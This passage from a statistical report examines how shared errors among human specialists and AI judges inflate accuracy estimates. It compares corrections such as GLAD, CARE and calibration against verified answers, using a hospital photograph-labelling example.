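There is much less evidence for human experts. Clinical coders translate the diagnoses in hospital letters into standard codes. *Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023) compared two coders' work with a gold standard. The coders matched it on 74% and 82% of all letters. They matched it on 86% and 89% of letters with one finding, but on only 0% and 40% of letters with several.

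These figures imply that about 14% of the letters had several findings. Even if the coders' errors were independent within each type of letter, both coders would be wrong on 0.86 × 0.14 × 0.11 + 0.14 × 1 × 0.6 = 9.7% of all letters, about twice the 4.7% expected if their errors were independent overall. This difference in difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.30, not far below that of the AI judges. This correlation would inflate a Dawid–Skene estimate less, though, because two coders who both fail on a complicated letter can easily choose different wrong codes.

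The retinal grades that Krause and colleagues collected suggest a weaker correlation. Three ophthalmologists who did not help set the adjudicated standard each missed about a quarter of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. If their misses were independent, their majority vote would have missed 30 to 33 cases. It missed 34, whereas a correlation of 0.2 would have produced about 41 misses. But the retina specialists who set the standard may have overlooked the same early cases as the ophthalmologists, and any such cases would be missing from the 210.

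Kohli also estimated that ten people labelling the same items would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which corresponds to correlations between 0.08 and 0.17. This comparison understates how often people share mistakes, because the correct answer was the majority label of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. They were also crowd workers, not experts with a common training.

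Mistakes are likely to be less correlated among people than among AI judges, because language models learn from much the same text, while people also make slips from tiredness or haste that nobody else repeats. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks could still have a correlation closer to the models' than to the crowd's. For specialists who choose between two classes and are right 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 raises the one-coin estimate of their accuracy to 91.1%, and a correlation of 0.39 raises it to 94.2%. The hospital shouldn't assume that either correlation applies to its own specialists. Models also keep changing, and several of Kohli's nine are already old.

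### Corrections that use only the labels

Whitehill and colleagues proposed one of the best-known corrections, GLAD, in 2009. It gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label to

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

An easy item has a large β, so every able annotator gets it right. As β approaches zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. GLAD can therefore represent photographs so hard that the specialists guess, but not ones that good specialists usually get wrong, because β is never negative. If the specialists all gave the same wrong answer, that would raise GLAD's estimate of β, as if the photograph were easy.

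GLAD also needs more labels than the hospital has. If the two classes are equally common, difficulty can't be estimated even from three labels per item. Three labels either all match, which makes three agreeing pairs, or split two to one, which makes one agreeing pair. The share of unanimous items can therefore be calculated from the pairwise agreement rate and adds no information. Estimating difficulty takes at least four labels on the same item. With two labels per photograph, the software will still return a difficulty for each photograph, but the estimate will mostly reflect the prior distribution.

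The random-effects models that Keddie and colleagues tested estimate how strongly item difficulty affects each annotator, but not the difficulty of each item. They largely removed the bias when the assumed form of dependence was correct. With separate sensitivities and specificities, they need at least four labels on the same item, because with three, the model without random effects already has as many parameters as there are independent frequencies of label patterns.

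A hospital could buy those extra labels for a small part of its archive. Philipp and colleagues chose their shared core of questions at random, and the ten physicians judged these questions without discussion or joint training. A random-effects model could therefore estimate the dependence from the core and apply it to the other questions. If they had chosen the core for its difficulty, the estimate would not apply to the rest.

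Another approach is to assume that errors are related only within known groups, such as specialists who trained together. The hospital then compares only specialists from different groups. Suppose its twelve specialists come from three medical schools, four from each. If the hospital assigned the 600 photographs only to the 48 pairs from different schools, each specialist's estimated accuracy would have a standard error of 5.1 points, compared with 4.9 when all 66 pairs share photographs. This design would therefore protect against errors shared within a school with very little loss of precision. With only two schools, the overlap graph would be bipartite, and the accuracies would not be identifiable.

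The method depends on knowing the right groups, and company is evidently the wrong way to group AI judges. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to learn the structure from the scores themselves. CARE assumes that hidden factors influence all the judges. One is an item's true quality, and the others are confounders, such as a liking for long answers. CARE splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into two parts, a sparse one for direct links between particular judges and a simpler one for the hidden factors. One version, CARE-SVD, estimates the factors directly from the second part. The other, CARE-Tensor, uses the sparse part to sort the judges into three groups whose errors are independent once quality and confounder are known. It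 then recovers each judge's behaviour from three-way averages across the groups, much as having a third label per item makes this possible in the ordinary Dawid–Skene model.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small language models that scored every item. They used one dataset on toxic comments and five on which of two texts people prefer.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
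|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 69.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.7% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six datasets, by 8 points on average. GLAD gained less than 2 points on average, almost all of it from Summarize, and did worse than majority vote on three datasets. Dawid–Skene varied the most, losing 15 points on two datasets and gaining more than 10 on another. CARE-SVD was best on two datasets but 8 points below majority vote on SHP, so a user without known answers would have to guess which version of CARE to trust. The comparison leaves out the best single judge, which easily beat the panel on three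 of Kohli's four datasets.

CARE must still identify which hidden factor is quality. By default it takes the strongest one, assuming that judges respond to quality more than to anything else. If a shared mistake affects the judges more strongly than quality does, CARE will treat the mistake as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items with human ratings when the default is doubtful.

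The hospital could not use CARE on its present data. CARE-Tensor needs at least three labels per item, one from each group. CARE-SVD needs only the covariances between pairs of specialists. Two labels per photograph are enough to estimate these in principle, but nine photographs per pair are far too few. A more basic problem is that if equally good specialists all share the same mistakes, a single factor explains the data perfectly. Of all these corrections, only the one based on known groups is workable with two labels per item, and none works with one.

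### Checking some items against verified answers

A verified answer comes from a source that doesn't share the specialists' mistakes, such as a later examination or a more sensitive scan. Another opinion from a colleague with the same training doesn't count as verification, because the colleague may make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, the specialists all give the same wrong answer on 10% of photographs, and the one-coin model estimates their accuracy at 91.1% instead of 81%. With two labels per photograph, the model predicts that both specialists will be wrong on 0.089², or 0.8%, of photographs. Both are actually wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%.

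If the hospital verifies 100 random photographs, it should find about 11 that both specialists got wrong, whereas the model predicts about one. The chance of finding four or more is below 1% if the model is right and above 99% if the shared error is real. One hundred photographs are therefore enough to show that the model is badly wrong.

A sample of 100 verified photographs gives only a rough estimate of how common shared mistakes are. If the hospital finds them in 11 photographs, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 19%. It would need about 185 verified photographs to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate from a 5% rate. A sample of 100 also has a 37% chance of missing a shared mistake that affects 1% of photographs. The sample can't replace the model's estimates for individual specialists, because each would have labelled only about 17 of the verified photographs,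 which gives a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

The hospital can use the sample to correct the probabilities attached to the labels, a step called calibration. Two specialists would agree on about 84 of the 100 verified photographs, and the hospital would find that roughly 87% of those answers are right, give or take 4 points, compared with the model's estimate of 99%. It can then use 87% for every photograph in the archive on which two specialists agree, though it still won't know which answers are wrong. Calibration also works with a single label per photograph, in which case the hospital measures how often that label is right.

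*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested calibration on panels of 38 to 174 AI judges and reward models. Before calibration, Dawid–Skene was severely overconfident. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, it chose the right response 70.9% of the time, but its probabilities had an average log loss of 1.68, worse than the 0.69 from giving every pair a probability of 50%.

Li reports that a few dozen to a few hundred verified labels solved the problem. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. These gains are hard to believe. After calibration, even the plain majority vote on JudgeBench had a loss of 0.023, which would normally require being right more than 99% of the time. But calibration only rescales the vote, which was right 70.4% of the time. The most likely explanation is that nearly all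 the correct answers in the data had the same label, so calibration could learn to predict that label regardless of the judges' votes. The case for calibrating rests on the arithmetic of random samples, and Li's figures are not a reliable guide to how many labels it takes.

Verifying only the photographs on which specialists disagree would miss every shared mistake, as adjudication does. Verifying a sample of the photographs on which they agree is slightly better than verifying a random sample of all photographs, because both specialists are wrong on 13% of the photographs they agree on, compared with 10.9% of all photographs.

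*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) offers a better way to choose items when the annotators are AI judges. Its model, which is related to the random-effects models, splits each judge's stated confidence into effects of the item, the judge and the way the question was put, such as the order of the two answers. An item gets a high risk score if the panel is uncertain, if one judge's confidence doesn't match what would be expected from the other judges, or if putting the question differently would change the answer. Computing the score requires no verified labels.

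On Chatbot-Arena, the panel's majority was wrong on 34% of items. In the half that the score rated safest, 19.5% were wrong, compared with 22.2% in the half for which Dawid–Skene gave the highest certainty. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the figures were 6.2% and 9.3%. Ba and colleagues also report better detection of errors on which the judges agree. But many errors remain in the safer half of Chatbot-Arena, and the score would also rate as safe a mistake that every judge makes confidently under every wording. The hospital should therefore choose some of the photographs it verifies at random, even if it targets the rest. When it estimates error rates, it should weight each verified photograph by the inverse of its chance of selection.

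This check is needed even when average accuracy is high. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a language model with 95% accuracy can still bias a study if its errors are related to what the study measures. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of photographs, and early disease appears in 10% of those from one clinic and none from the other. A labeller that misses every early case and makes no other mistakes is 95% accurate, but its estimate of the difference in disease rates between the clinics is off by 10 percentage points.

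### Overseers and experts who use the same AI

Shared errors can also come from a shared tool. Suppose an overseer is a person who checks diagnoses with the help of an AI system, and the hospital wants to score the overseer by comparing their labels with its specialists' labels. If the specialists use the same system, they and the overseer will sometimes adopt the same wrong suggestion.

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time. Each person accepts its suggestion without further thought on 70% of photographs, chosen independently, and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is also right 90% of the time. Everyone is then right 90% of the time. The overseer and a specialist both accept the suggestion on 49% of photographs, where they always agree, and on the other 51% they agree at the usual rate of 82%. Overall, they agree on 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.82 = 90.8% of photographs.

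If the hospital knows that the specialists are 90% accurate and applies the usual correction for their errors, it estimates the overseer's accuracy as (0.908 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 101%. If it takes the specialists' accuracy from a Dawid–Skene model instead, it estimates that they and the overseer are each 95.2% accurate, and nothing looks wrong. An overseer who works without the system and is right 95% of the time would agree with the specialists on only 86% of photographs, so the hospital would prefer the overseer who uses the system, even though that overseer is less accurate.

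In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians checked AI-written medical reasoning for wrong steps, starting from labels that a system had proposed, and any labels they accepted counted as their own. On 1,000 cases that two physicians reviewed separately, they agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps. In the one-coin model, that would imply an accuracy of about 92%. But the agreement includes every step on which both physicians kept the system's label, and some of those labels may be wrong.

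The hospital can test for this kind of dependence without verified answers by hiding the AI's suggestion from the specialists on a random half of the photographs. In the example, the overseer's agreement with the specialists would be 90.8% when they see the suggestion and 82% when they don't. With about 230 photographs in each half, the hospital would detect this difference 80% of the time. The 82% is the right figure to correct, because (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 gives the overseer's true accuracy of 90%. Recording each specialist's answer before showing the suggestion would serve the same purpose.

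Hiding the system's suggestion removes only the errors people copy from it. If the system learned from the labels of similar specialists, it may label early disease as healthy, as they do, and an overseer who follows it will then agree with specialists who have never seen its output. Only verified answers protect against this. In the example, the overseer and a specialist are both wrong on 5.4% of photographs, while the Dawid–Skene model predicts 0.2%. A random sample of 100 photographs with verified answers would include at least two of these shared errors about 97% of the time.
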